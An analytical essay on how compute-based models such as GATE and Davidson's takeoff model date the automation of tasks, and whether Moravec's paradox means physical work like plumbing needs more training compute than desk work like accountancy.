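# Moravec's paradox and the compute requirements of physical tasks in models of automation

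## How training compute becomes a date for automation

Some models built by economists and AI researchers use training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI system, to forecast when machines will be able to do the work that people are now paid to do. Harder tasks seem to require more training compute, and the amount developers can afford grows each year at a rate that can be estimated. The models assign a compute requirement to every task in the economy and project this growth forward. The forecast date for each task is the year when developers can afford the compute it requires.

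If a model dates automation by compute (computation as a resource), its dates depend heavily on the compute requirement it assigns to each task. Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are harder for machines than formal reasoning, suggests that a plumber's work should have a higher requirement than an accountant's. But a task can be harder for machines without needing more compute. A plumbing robot might instead lack practice data or good enough hands, and a compute requirement doesn't measure either.

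### What the models count

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures its speed. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a simulation of AI and the world economy, uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its benchmark. The chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year at full speed. The two units are easy to confuse. A footnote in *GATE* defines FLOP as operations per second, although the size of a training run is a total number of operations.

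Training compute varies so widely that forecasters describe it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built GATE, puts the largest training run at the start of 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 500 times as much, or 2.7 orders of magnitude more, and would take roughly 1,600 H100s a year at their rated speed.

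Raw FLOP understates progress because algorithms improve too. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. If a laboratory uses 10²⁶ FLOP both this year and next, but next year's methods need half as many operations for the same result, its effective compute next year is 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in this year's terms. Erdil and colleagues cite studies in which the raw compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score halves every 9 to 16 months. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives recent growth as 3.6-fold a year in physical compute and 3.0-fold in algorithmic efficiency, or about 10.7-fold together. It takes these figures from a 2025 review by John Crox, which drew on Epoch AI's data. A convenient rule of thumb is that effective compute grows by about one order of magnitude a year.

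Making an AI system takes training compute, and operating it takes running compute (also called inference or runtime compute). Developers need the training compute only once, since they can copy the finished model as often as they like, but every hour of work uses more running compute. Epoch AI gives the example of an early program for recognising printed characters, which needed about a million operations per character. Reading 20 characters a second for a year would take somewhat under 10¹⁵ FLOP, which an H100 can perform in a second.

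In these models, the date when a task can be automated depends on its training requirement, the effective compute needed to train a system that can do it. Extra running compute can take a system a little beyond its training, because a system can solve harder problems by working on them for longer. Erdil and colleagues treat one to two orders of magnitude of extra running compute as equivalent to about one order of magnitude of training compute, up to a ceiling. Going past that ceiling requires a larger training run.

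### From a line of tasks to a calendar

The modeller first orders the economy's tasks by the training compute they require, from lowest to highest. *GATE* places them on a scale from 0 to 1. A task's position determines how much compute it needs and is the only thing that sets it apart from other tasks, so the model has no label for manual or clerical work.

Next, the modeller sets the training compute required to automate each task, in practice by choosing two levels of compute instead of estimating every task separately. The higher level is the full-automation requirement, written T, which is the training requirement of the hardest task. The lower is the level at which the automated share of tasks begins to rise above today's. The distance between them, in orders of magnitude, is the FLOP gap, an idea that Erdil and colleagues take from Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how quickly AI might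 go from partial to complete automation. They spread the tasks evenly between the two levels on a logarithmic scale. As compute grows, automation spreads gradually through the economy if the gap is wide, but happens mostly in a short period near the end if it is narrow.

The modeller then projects the effective compute of the largest training run, using trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms. A task becomes automatable in the year the projected compute reaches the task's requirement.

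A toy economy illustrates the arithmetic. It has five tasks of equal value. The largest training run in year 0 uses 10²⁶ effective FLOP, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. The tasks' compute requirements are invented.

| Task | Training requirement (effective FLOP) | Automatable from | Share of tasks automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a meeting | 10²⁵ | already | 20% |
| Preparing a firm's accounts | 10²⁸ | year 2 | 40% |
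| Drafting a merger contract | 10³⁰ | year 4 | 60% |
| Stocking supermarket shelves | 10³¹ | year 5 | 80% |
| Repairing a leaking pipe in an old house | 10³⁴ | year 8 | 100% |

Here T is 10³⁴. Automation starts to rise at 10²⁸, so the FLOP gap is six orders of magnitude. The date of full automation follows from one line of algebra:

years to full automation = (log₁₀ T − log₁₀ C₀) / g

where C₀ is the effective compute of today's largest training run and g is growth in orders of magnitude per year. In the toy economy that gives (34 − 26) / 1 = 8.

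Only the hardest task appears in that formula, so the accountant's requirement could double or fall by a factor of a thousand and full automation would still arrive in year 8. The plumber's requirement matters only while it is the highest. If it fell from 10³⁴ to 10²⁹, the shelf-stocker's requirement would set the date at year 5. If the shelf-stocker's also fell below 10³⁰, the contract lawyer's would set the date at year 4, and physical work would have no effect on it. Physical work therefore delays the forecast only if some physical task is harder for machines than *every* desk task; it is not enough for plumbing to be harder than accountancy. The length of the delay depends on how much harder the physical task is. In the table the margin is four orders of magnitude, which delays full automation by four years if compute grows tenfold a year.

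The same margin means a longer delay if growth is slower. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, an order of magnitude would take 1.8 years instead of one, the four-year margin would become seven years, and the pipe task would not be automated until year 14.

The toy model leaves out a feedback loop that the full models include. In *GATE*, automating some tasks raises output, which funds more chips and research and so makes effective compute grow faster. The tasks in the middle of the line therefore affect the final date, because automating them helps fund the automation of the rest. The FLOP gap matters in *GATE* for the same reason, although it does not affect the year 8 result in the toy model. Epoch AI presents the resulting dates as forecasts conditional on the chosen inputs and says they do not represent its own view.

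### Where the method comes from

The idea is fifty years old, and it began with eyesight. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, argued that AI was making disappointing progress because its computers were about a million times too weak. He got there from the eye. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated an image as a million points. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operation to an image, and the eye takes in about ten images a second, so he credited human vision with 10,000 such whole-image operations a second. A PDP-10, a standard research computer of the day, needed 160 seconds for one. Multiply the two and the machine falls short by a factor of 1.6 million. (He then knocked off a factor of ten or so, on the grounds that a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every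 picture.)

Moravec drew a comparison with flight. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly," and argued that engineers learn aerodynamics fastest once they have engines strong enough to get a bad aeroplane off the ground.

Moravec thought electronics could close the 1.6-million-fold gap in a decade. Looking back, Erdil and colleagues read the same figure as a forecast of about forty years at the pace of Moore's law, which gives 2016, and they call it remarkably accurate. Both readings use the same requirement, and the thirty-year difference comes entirely from the growth rate, so one should probably be a bit wary of calling the forecast accurate.

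*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) raised an objection within weeks. The note, apparently by the AI pioneer John McCarthy (its file carries the initials JMC), expresses doubt that the ideas of the time would yield human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. If the objection holds for some task, that task has no finite training requirement under current methods and can't be placed in the line-up.

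Moravec compared the speed of a running computer with the speed of a nervous system. Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates how much computation it would take to *train* a system capable enough to transform the economy. Her main estimates multiply three quantities: the computation the model performs per second of its own experience (around 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central figure for the brain), the length of experience it needs before it can tell whether it is doing well, and the number of such stretches it must learn from. Her median runs from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending mostly on whether the required length of experience is seconds or years. Epoch AI, in an explainer on the report, describes compute as a measurable proxy for when such a system will arrive.

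Cotra's calculation uses a single compute threshold, whereas later models use a sequence of tasks. She still expected some work to be automated early, and guessed that models trained on short stretches of experience could automate, or make far more efficient, over 5% of economically valuable labour. Her examples included customer service and repetitive manual work in factories. Davidson's 2023 model replaced the threshold with a range from partial to complete automation, and in 2025 GATE included a similar range in a model of economic growth.

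*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts Cotra's median at 2053 and Davidson's at 2043, and reports that Crox got 2030 when he reran Davidson's model with newer growth figures. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Crox found 10.7-fold growth. Most of the error came from their assumption that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, which the later estimate put at 200%.

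Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from a study of image classifiers, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that the apparent rate can differ tenfold between an easy task and a hard one. It also quotes her worry that reducing the compute needed for training might require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. Effective compute applies a single efficiency multiplier to every task. A better method for learning tax law from text therefore counts in full towards the compute required to automate plumbing, whether or not it helps a robot learn to grip a wet pipe. Crediting robots with progress made on other tasks can bring forward a model's date for automating plumbing, even if its builders didn't intend it.

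### Three end points

People use "full automation" for at least three different events, and the plumber matters differently to each.

The earliest date is when AI could do every cognitive task, meaning everything a person can do without bodily action, for instance through a computer. Davidson's model is meant to estimate this date. In the toy economy it is year 4, when AI can do the merger contract, and it doesn't depend on the compute requirement for pipe repair.

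From here on, "full automation" means the point at which AI could do every task, including physical ones. Epoch AI defines the parameter T in GATE as the effective compute needed to train systems that can automate all tasks. Its label, "AGI training requirements", can be confusing because many writers use AGI (artificial general intelligence) for the cognitive milestone alone. The two milestones are four years apart in the toy economy. The question about plumbers and accountants concerns full automation.

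Training compute alone cannot determine when machines will actually do all the work. A system that can repair a pipe in year 8 still needs running compute for every hour on the job, and in *GATE*, AI takes over a task only where the benefit exceeds the cost. The system also needs a body, which someone has to manufacture, sell and maintain. The law may reserve some jobs for people. Erdil and colleagues mention lawyers and judges as examples, but leave such rules out of the current model. Human plumbers could be busy for years after their work becomes automatable under the formula.

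## What Moravec's paradox says about computation

Moravec's paradox, as Moravec stated it, is a claim about computing power. The human nervous system devotes a huge amount of well-organised computation to seeing and moving and hardly any to arithmetic, so a machine needs far more computing power to match people at seeing than at arithmetic. The name is also popularly used for the broader claim that whatever people find hard is easy for machines, and vice versa. A model that uses compute to predict when tasks will be automated can only use Moravec's version, because the popular one is not about compute.

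### Moravec's texts

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) wrote that the tasks on which computers had disappointed most were "those that humans do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common sense reasoning." He blamed slow hardware, as he did in his essay on raw power. The list includes common sense reasoning, so even in 1976 the tasks he considered hard were not all physical.

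The best-known statement of the paradox comes from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a critique by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, reprints the key passages. Moravec wrote that computers can fairly easily reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that a one-year-old's perception and mobility are "difficult or impossible" to give them. He attributed this to evolution, since the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of surviving in the world, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and people are still bad at it. He concluded that reasoning isn't very difficult in itself and that "it just seems so when we do it."

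In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) rated the average computer of the day as a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and theorem-proving, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. These ratings span twelve orders of magnitude, but whether modellers can use that figure depends on how he arrived at it.

### From the retina to the whole brain

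Moravec's later estimates start from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand its job well and robot-vision programs do something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the steps. A million fibres leave the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second. A vision program spends about 100 instructions on each detection, so a computer needs 10⁹ instructions a second to stand in for a retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, and multiplying the two gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second. (An instruction isn't quite a FLOP, but at this level of precision the difference hardly matters.)

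The scaling is the weak step. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he had scaled by the number of neurons in *Mind Children* and got 10¹³. He later switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the answer rose tenfold. The neuron counts he printed in 1998, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give 10¹². Scaling by volume instead of by those neuron counts therefore raises the estimate a hundredfold. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec called the step "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges."

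Moravec thought chess offered a check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, one thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took the close match as support. But nobody had measured that fraction, and one thirtieth is the value that makes the two numbers agree. A brain estimate ten times higher would have passed the same check with a fraction of one three-hundredth.

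Here are his 1998 figures side by side:

| Performance to match | Computing power needed (instructions per second) |
|---|---|
| A person doing arithmetic | less than 1 |
| The retina's edge and motion detection | 10⁹ |
| World-champion chess | 3 × 10¹² |
| The whole brain | 10¹⁴ |

The gap between the top and bottom rows comes from how well evolution has organised the brain for each task. The brain's computing power is equivalent to 10¹⁴ instructions a second, but it manages less than one a second on arithmetic. Champion chess took about 3,000 times as much computing power as the retina's work, and only one and a half orders of magnitude less than the whole brain has, so the table doesn't show that reasoning needs little computation and perception needs a lot.

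Moravec also described the order as a landscape that rising computer power slowly floods. Arithmetic and rote memory lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. People do a good deal of their social interaction through a computer, so at least part of it is cognitive work. A physical task delays full automation in these models only if it is harder than *every* cognitive task, and the landscape gives no particular reason to think any physical task is.

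*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, the sceptical 1976 note that John McCarthy apparently wrote, questions whether speed was what machines lacked. A slow computer can do a fast computer's work given enough time. On Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could do everything the human visual system does with a single picture in 160,000 seconds, or about two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so he should have been able to show a machine that saw well but slowly. He had no such machine, presumably because nobody knew which operations to apply.

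Moravec's 1976 essay suggests a reasonable reply. His vision program took several minutes per image, and he often needed tens of images to judge a change, so each experiment took hours. He couldn't reasonably try any idea that slowed the program down another tenfold. On this view, researchers need far more computing power to find a program that sees than to run it once. This is closer to how today's models use compute, though Moravec did not quantify the difference.

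### Erdil's version

Ege Erdil's *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) adapts the argument to neural networks, which developers train instead of programming by hand. Erdil, then at Epoch AI and the first author of *GATE*, calls this version speculative. Its five premises are not equally strong.

Erdil starts with the speed of the brain, which he puts at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. He treats each firing of a synapse as roughly one multiplication and addition, and assumes that a synapse fires between one and 100 times a second. He refers readers to a report by Joe Carlsmith for more detailed estimates. Moravec's 10¹⁴ is at the bottom of Erdil's range, and Cotra's central figure, 10¹⁵, is in the middle. The width of the range matters less for the question about plumbers and accountants, because if the brain is ten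 times faster than Erdil assumes, the estimates for physical and cognitive tasks both rise tenfold and the ratio between them stays the same.

The next premise is that the genome is too small to store the information in the brain's connections. At one byte per synapse, that information takes up about 100 terabytes. The genome has 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes, though two bits per pair would make it 750. Either figure is more than 100,000 times too small, so evolution can't have set the connections one by one. Erdil concludes that evolution shaped the brain's architecture, its learning algorithm and some basic instincts, and that each person learns the rest.

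The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion is less certain for movement than for mathematics. Moravec made a similar argument in 1998, but included a comparison that weighs against the conclusion. He noted that an insect's genome of a few hundred million bits is enough to specify the connections of its hundred thousand neurons, and insects fly and navigate. The human genome is about twenty times as large. It is too small to specify a whole brain, but it could specify a lot of ready-made circuitry for balance or grasping. Foals, for example, walk within hours of birth. If part of the training for old skills happened through evolution, then counting only what happens within one lifetime leaves that part out, and the omission is largest for the physical skills at issue here.

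That lifetime count is Erdil's third premise. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at the brain's speed, a person has done 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP of training by age 30. The largest AI training run at the start of 2025 already exceeded that range. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) takes 10²⁴ as a central value and says developers passed it about two years earlier.

His figure is a total for everything a person learns, so it doesn't show how much compute a single skill takes. Splitting it up by learning time gives the opposite of Moravec's order. Moravec's example of something hard for machines was the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. A year is about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, which at the same speeds comes to between 3 × 10²¹ and 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A research mathematician needs roughly the full thirty years, so the child's skills take about thirty times less training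 than the mathematician's. Any reason for physical skills to take more compute for a machine has to come from the rest of the argument.

Erdil argues that if leading AI systems already use more compute and data than a brain and still can't do everything a person can, the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks. It doesn't have them for every task, since many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer complicated questions about them reasonably well, which no person can do. He expects the brain's advantage to be greatest for skills that are old and that mattered a lot for survival, because natural selection acted on them strongly and for a long time. Moravec's explanation relies mainly on a skill's age. Erdil points out that age can't be enough, since basic communication is old and computers exchange information far faster than people do. He argues that selection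 for communication was weak because being good at it gains an animal little when the rest of its species is bad at it.

The argument also requires that there was room for improvement. If evolution found the best possible way to control a limb early on, the next few hundred million years added nothing. Erdil acknowledges this problem and cites the poor performance of current AI on some tasks as evidence that longer optimisation produces better designs. He grants that this evidence isn't decisive. The reasoning is also a little circular, because he wants evolution to explain that same poor performance.

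Erdil concludes that machines with worse algorithms need more compute or more data for those skills, which is the part of his argument that matters for the models. He expects developers to build the first human-level systems this way, using extra training and running compute to make up for algorithms worse than the brain's. That seems plausible, but he doesn't say how much extra compute a worse algorithm requires. A learning algorithm that is worse than the brain's at controlling a hand might need ten times the compute, or a billion times, or it might need recordings of hands at work that no amount of compute can replace. That possible need for data makes the result hard to express in FLOP.

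### Variance between people, and the jobs it points to

Nobody can directly measure how strongly evolution selected for a skill, so Erdil suggests using how much people differ at it after the same amount of training as a proxy. Long, strong selection leaves little variation. He says genes could easily make one person ten times as productive in mathematical research as another, but they don't make anyone's metabolism ten times as efficient as someone else's. He thinks this also explains why the paradox surprises people, who judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers stand above everyone else. Chess therefore looks harder to them than language, and language harder than controlling one's muscles, but the order is reversed for machines.

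Variance between people is an imperfect measure, because low variance can mean either that evolution perfected a skill or that there was never much to perfect. People hardly differ at saying which of two lamps is brighter, for example, a task that is also trivial for machines. The tenfold difference between mathematicians is in output, and might reflect a much smaller difference in ability. Erdil treats variance as "one signal among many", which seems about right.

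He therefore expects AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science relatively early, along with software engineering, writing novels, composing music, and much of what senior managers do that doesn't require their presence. He expects the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. He distinguishes jobs by the dexterity they require, not by whether they are done in person. Teachers and pharmacists usually work face to face, but he doesn't think their jobs demand difficult perception or movement.

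### Narayanan's objections

Narayanan thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful. He says nobody has ever tested it. A proper test would involve rating a sample of tasks by their difficulty for people and for machines, then plotting the results.

He suspects the pattern comes from which tasks researchers talk about. They rarely discuss the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses. They also pay little attention to the many that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or deciphering lost scripts, because there has been almost no progress on them. They care about tasks that people can do and machines can't, because people show that those tasks are possible, and about tasks that machines do better than people, because that is useful. In that selection, difficulty for people and difficulty for machines look like opposites.

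This is a good objection to the popular version. It is weaker against Erdil's, because he explicitly rejects the idea that the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated. He thinks brains and artificial networks work in fundamentally similar ways, and that the peculiar mix of things natural selection happened to favor has obscured the correlation one would expect. He could add that modeling automation requires only an ordering of the tasks people do for pay, rather than a law about all possible tasks, and that those tasks are a definite list that wasn't chosen for its interest to AI researchers. It would still be useful for someone to sample tasks from that list and make the plot.

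Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. When Moravec called reasoning easy for machines, he had in mind programs like STRIPS, a 1970s system that planned how to stack blocks. Such programs worked in small worlds with complete rules but failed outside them, because reasoning about the real world takes common sense. Narayanan speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine can learn without the much older abilities it depends on.

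Erdil could accept much of this. His argument depends on the brain's algorithms being better for some skills than for others, not on a separate reasoning module. But if a good lawyer relies on the same ancient brain mechanisms as a good plumber, a machine may need something like them for both jobs. The compute requirement for legal work would then rise towards that for plumbing. This is probably Narayanan's most damaging point for the models, although he wasn't writing about them.

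Finally, he complains that the paradox has a poor record as a forecast. People used to cite computer vision as an example of it, and stopped when vision suddenly improved around 2012. He argues that robotics could improve just as suddenly at any time. Erdil agrees that progress can be sudden, but thinks that extrapolating from what AI can already do has a worse record. His 2025 essay reprints a 2016 table of what AI systems could and couldn't do, and neither programming nor mathematics appears in it. For tasks that AI can't do at all, he argues, a comparison with the brain may be the only information available.

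### Hard cases

Arithmetic fits the paradox, and Moravec used the calculation of π as his example. The largest calculation by hand, from 1873, took William Shanks several years and went wrong after the 527th digit, while a computer in 1989 produced more than a billion digits.

Chess is a weaker example of Moravec's paradox than its reputation suggests, because computers did not master it easily. Programmers took forty years to get from hopeless play to beating Kasparov, and in that time the number of move sequences a machine could examine grew ten-million-fold. But moving the pieces was still harder to automate than playing well. Moravec reported that in 1991 Carnegie Mellon University had two desk-sized computers playing at grandmaster level, while roboticists had only an unreliable machine for finding and moving the pieces.

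Erdil cites language as support for his view, since it is a recent skill, which would explain why fluent chatbots came before autonomous robots. But vision is far older than language, and machines got good at recognising objects roughly a decade before they could hold a conversation. Erdil can reply that naming the object in a photograph is a small part of what eyes and brains do, or, because data is half of his rule, that developers had plenty of labelled photographs. The rule can then fit most outcomes, though, because early success at an old skill can be attributed to good data and late success at a new one to a lack of it.

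The breakthrough in image recognition is still the best evidence for measuring the difficulty of perception in compute. Narayanan points out that researchers had most of the scientific ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, and says the delay came from the need for GPUs, the graphics chips that now train neural networks. He means this as a criticism of Moravec, who didn't predict the breakthrough, but it is at least as good a vindication of Moravec's older thesis that machines saw badly because they lacked computing power.

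In 1991 Moravec estimated that a first generation of general-purpose robots, able to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals, would need a billion operations a second. He expected them between about 2000 and 2010. A single H100 now performs about a million times that many operations a second, but robots that can do these chores are still not in common use. Moravec expected machines with all-round human reasoning between 2030 and 2040, decades after the household robots, so he did not expect physical work to be automated last.

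How much computation driving requires depends on what counts as the task. By 1998, a computer running 100 million instructions a second could follow a road, as Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicle showed on long trips. Waymo, the self-driving car company, began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and Narayanan considers self-driving cars already much safer than human drivers. Computers could therefore follow a road decades before they could drive without a human. A modeller who gives "driving" one training requirement has to decide how reliable the driver must be, and the same is true for plumbing.

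AI's progress in mathematics fits Erdil's account. Mathematics is new in evolutionary terms, and his 2025 essay describes a sudden jump in language models' performance at it when developers let them compute for longer before answering. But Narayanan's explanation would also predict this. He suggests that AI gets good at tasks where it can check its own answers millions of times, as in chess, and much of mathematics allows that too. Legal argument would be a better test of the two theories. It is new in evolutionary terms and people differ a lot in their ability at it, so Erdil should expect AI to get good at it early. Nobody can check a legal argument automatically, so on Narayanan's account AI should get good at it late.

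### Why an order is not a size

Suppose Erdil is right, and the hardest physical task needs more training compute than the hardest cognitive one. A modeller still has to decide how much more. Call the difference, in orders of magnitude, the physical premium, m:

m = log₁₀ (requirement of the hardest physical task) − log₁₀ (requirement of the hardest cognitive task)

Suppose the hardest cognitive task needs 10³⁰ effective FLOP and compute grows tenfold a year. If the hardest physical task needs 10³⁰·¹, m is 0.1 and full automation comes about five weeks after cognitive automation. If it needs 10⁴⁰, m is 10 and the gap is ten years. Plumbing is automated after accounting in both cases, so evidence about the order of automation fits both equally well.

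Moravec's factor of a million doesn't provide the missing value of m. It is, to within a factor of ten, his estimate of the whole brain's computing speed divided by the speed of a 1991 desktop computer. It therefore compares a person with an old computer, whereas m compares one task with another. It also refers to running compute, not training compute. Setting m = 6 on this basis would mean using a ratio that faster chips have since made obsolete.

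Erdil's figures don't give a value for m either. His lifetime estimate is a single total for all skills, and splitting it by age makes the premium negative. The remaining explanation is the brain's better algorithms, on which his only bounds are extremely loose. In the 2025 essay he argues that finding an algorithm as good as the brain's should take less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP of search, a ceiling he derives from the physical limits on how much computation evolution could have done. Developers had by then used perhaps 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP in total. He spreads his uncertainty evenly over the 15 to 19 orders of magnitude in between, which gives roughly a 20% chance that another thousandfold increase is enough. But this estimate covers the compute needed to find a good algorithm, while the premium depends on how much extra training a bad one needs, for which he offers no range.

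The delay between AI that can do all desk work and competent robots can be used to estimate m only if a lack of compute caused the delay. In that case, an eight-year delay during which effective compute grew tenfold a year would suggest an m of about 8. If the delay was instead due to a lack of practice data or better hands, m could be zero.

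## Where physical tasks stand in the existing models

Neither Davidson's Full Takeoff Model nor GATE contains a value for m, the physical premium. Davidson's forecast stops when AI can do every cognitive task, so it doesn't seem to need one. GATE's forecast runs until AI can do every task, including physical ones such as plumbing, but it doesn't identify which tasks on its scale are physical. Both models still imply something about physical work, though in Davidson's case most of it is in the footnotes.

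### Which side of the line the plumber is on

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how many years will pass between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could automate all of them. AI could "readily" automate a task only if organisations would find it profitable to rearrange their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, so an hour of a surgeon's time counts for more than an hour of a cleaner's. He starts at 20% because a few one-off successes might account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

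Davidson's example of a one-off success is automating driving. Driving fits his definition of a cognitive task, which is broader than work people can do through a computer. In a footnote to his full *Takeoff speeds report*, he includes any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely and any part that the human brain does. For a plumber, this includes seeing and hearing the problem, choosing a plan, and "deciding what specific actions to take second by second."

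Taken literally, Davidson's wording makes most of what Moravec was writing about cognitive, leaving only the body's part as physical, because the brain does nearly all the computation behind seeing and moving. In the toy economy, Davidson's end point falls in year 4, with the merger contract, only if "cognitive" means desk work. Under his wording it could be as late as year 8, because much of the difficulty of the leaking pipe for a machine is in working out what the hands should do next.

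The plumber example is a little less sweeping than the definition. An AI could satisfy the example without a robot by choosing an action every second and passing it through an earpiece to an untrained helper, whose own brain would handle grip and balance. The AI wouldn't need the fast, fine control that Moravec and Erdil think evolution perfected, which the definition also covers. Other passages suggest a narrower scope than either. Davidson writes that AI without robotics won't automate physical labour, and he measures AI's output by the number of *remote* workers it would take to match it.

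The ambiguity also affects the 20% figure. Suppose a plumber earns $300 a day, of which $60 is for quotes, phone calls and ordering parts. If cognitive work means desk work, a fifth of the plumber's pay counts. If it means whatever the brain does, almost all of it counts, because the plumber is thinking the whole time. Davidson weights each task by the time spent on it multiplied by hourly pay, which gives no way to divide a minute in which someone both decides and acts. He values the automation of 20% of cognitive tasks at about $10 trillion a year, a fifth of what the world pays for labour, but partly concedes the problem by noting that this is a bit high because many tasks have a physical component.

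His compute figure doesn't show which reading he intends. He puts the requirement for all cognitive tasks at 10³⁶ FLOP using 2020 algorithms. He took 10³⁵ from Cotra's report as the median for transformative AI, which he describes as AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold, and added one order of magnitude because doing every cognitive task is harder. That adjustment doesn't address physical tasks. Cotra's estimates depend mostly on the length of experience a system needs, which the size of the brain doesn't determine for either plumbing or law. So although she started from the computing power of the whole brain, including its motor areas, this doesn't establish that her figure already covers physical tasks.

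The model's median date for the end point is 2043 in Davidson's summary and 2045 in the online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. His footnote defines the end point more broadly than the automation of desk work, so neither is a date for automating desk work alone.

### Physical labour as equipment

The Full Takeoff Model has three production functions (equations that turn inputs into output), for goods and services, research into better chips, and research into better AI software. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, each takes the same kinds of input: capital, labour, effective compute, a level of automation, and a general productivity term. The model uses their output to calculate the economy's capital, compute and automation in the next period. The modeller sets the paths of labour and productivity in advance.

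The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a simplified equation for chip research:

I = K^α × L^((1−α)(1−f)) × C^((1−α)f)

Here I is the effective amount of research effort, K is laboratory equipment, L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the share of cognitive tasks that AI does. The exponent α is the share of the work that equipment does, and Davidson's best guess for it is 0.3. C drops out of the equation when f is 0, and L drops out when f is 1. The exponent on equipment stays at 0.3 whatever the value of f, so even when AI does all the cognitive tasks, ten times as much compute raises research effort by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five, unless the laboratories also buy more equipment.

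The full model more strictly limits how far plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another, so a shortage of equipment can eventually stop growth altogether. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers with no extra capital would raise world output about sixfold and progress in chip research about a hundredfold. In software research, the chips that run experiments take the place of laboratory equipment.

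Davidson's model has no separate term for physical work by people. It assumes that all the research work people do is cognitive, and a footnote suggests treating any that isn't as work done by physical capital. The work of a technician who loads silicon wafers into a machine would then count as work done by physical capital. The model treats the production of goods and services the same way, with a fixed share of tasks that only machines and equipment can do.

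In Davidson's model, work in the share reserved for equipment has no training requirement, so no amount of training compute automates it. It grows only when people invest in more capital. This is reasonable for a conveyor belt but fits shelf-stacking badly, because an accountant who loses their job can stack shelves instead. In the model, workers whose tasks AI takes over can move only to the remaining cognitive tasks. Better-trained AI also never enables robots to do the technician's part of the work in this model. Physical work can therefore slow the growth that pays for larger training runs, but it can't set the end date, because Davidson defines that date without it.

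### A separate scale for research

Davidson lets training requirements differ between kinds of work, but he divides the work by industry. His model tracks automation in goods and services separately from automation in research, where tasks have slightly lower requirements. He doesn't give a factor for the difference, but he offers an example in which AI may already have automated 40% of research tasks by the time it can automate 20% of tasks in the wider economy.

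Davidson's best guess is that automating 20% of cognitive tasks requires 10³² FLOP and automating all of them requires 10³⁶. If tasks were evenly spread between those points on a logarithmic scale, each order of magnitude would add 20 percentage points, so a 20-point lead for research would mean requirements about ten times lower. This rough estimate shouldn't carry much weight, since Davidson offers the 40% only as an example and calls his own method of filling in the other percentages "pretty hacky."

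Even so, allowing for the possibility that research is easier to automate shortens his median time between 20% and full cognitive automation from about four years to about three. He ranks this difference between research and other work fifth among the parameters that most affect that time. A modeller who can put chip design and retail on different scales could do the same for plumbing and accountancy, and the effect might be just as large.

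### What the FLOP gap leaves out

Davidson's FLOP gap is the increase in training compute needed to go from AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform all of them. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, and he considers anything from one to eight plausible. Almost none of his evidence comes from robotics.

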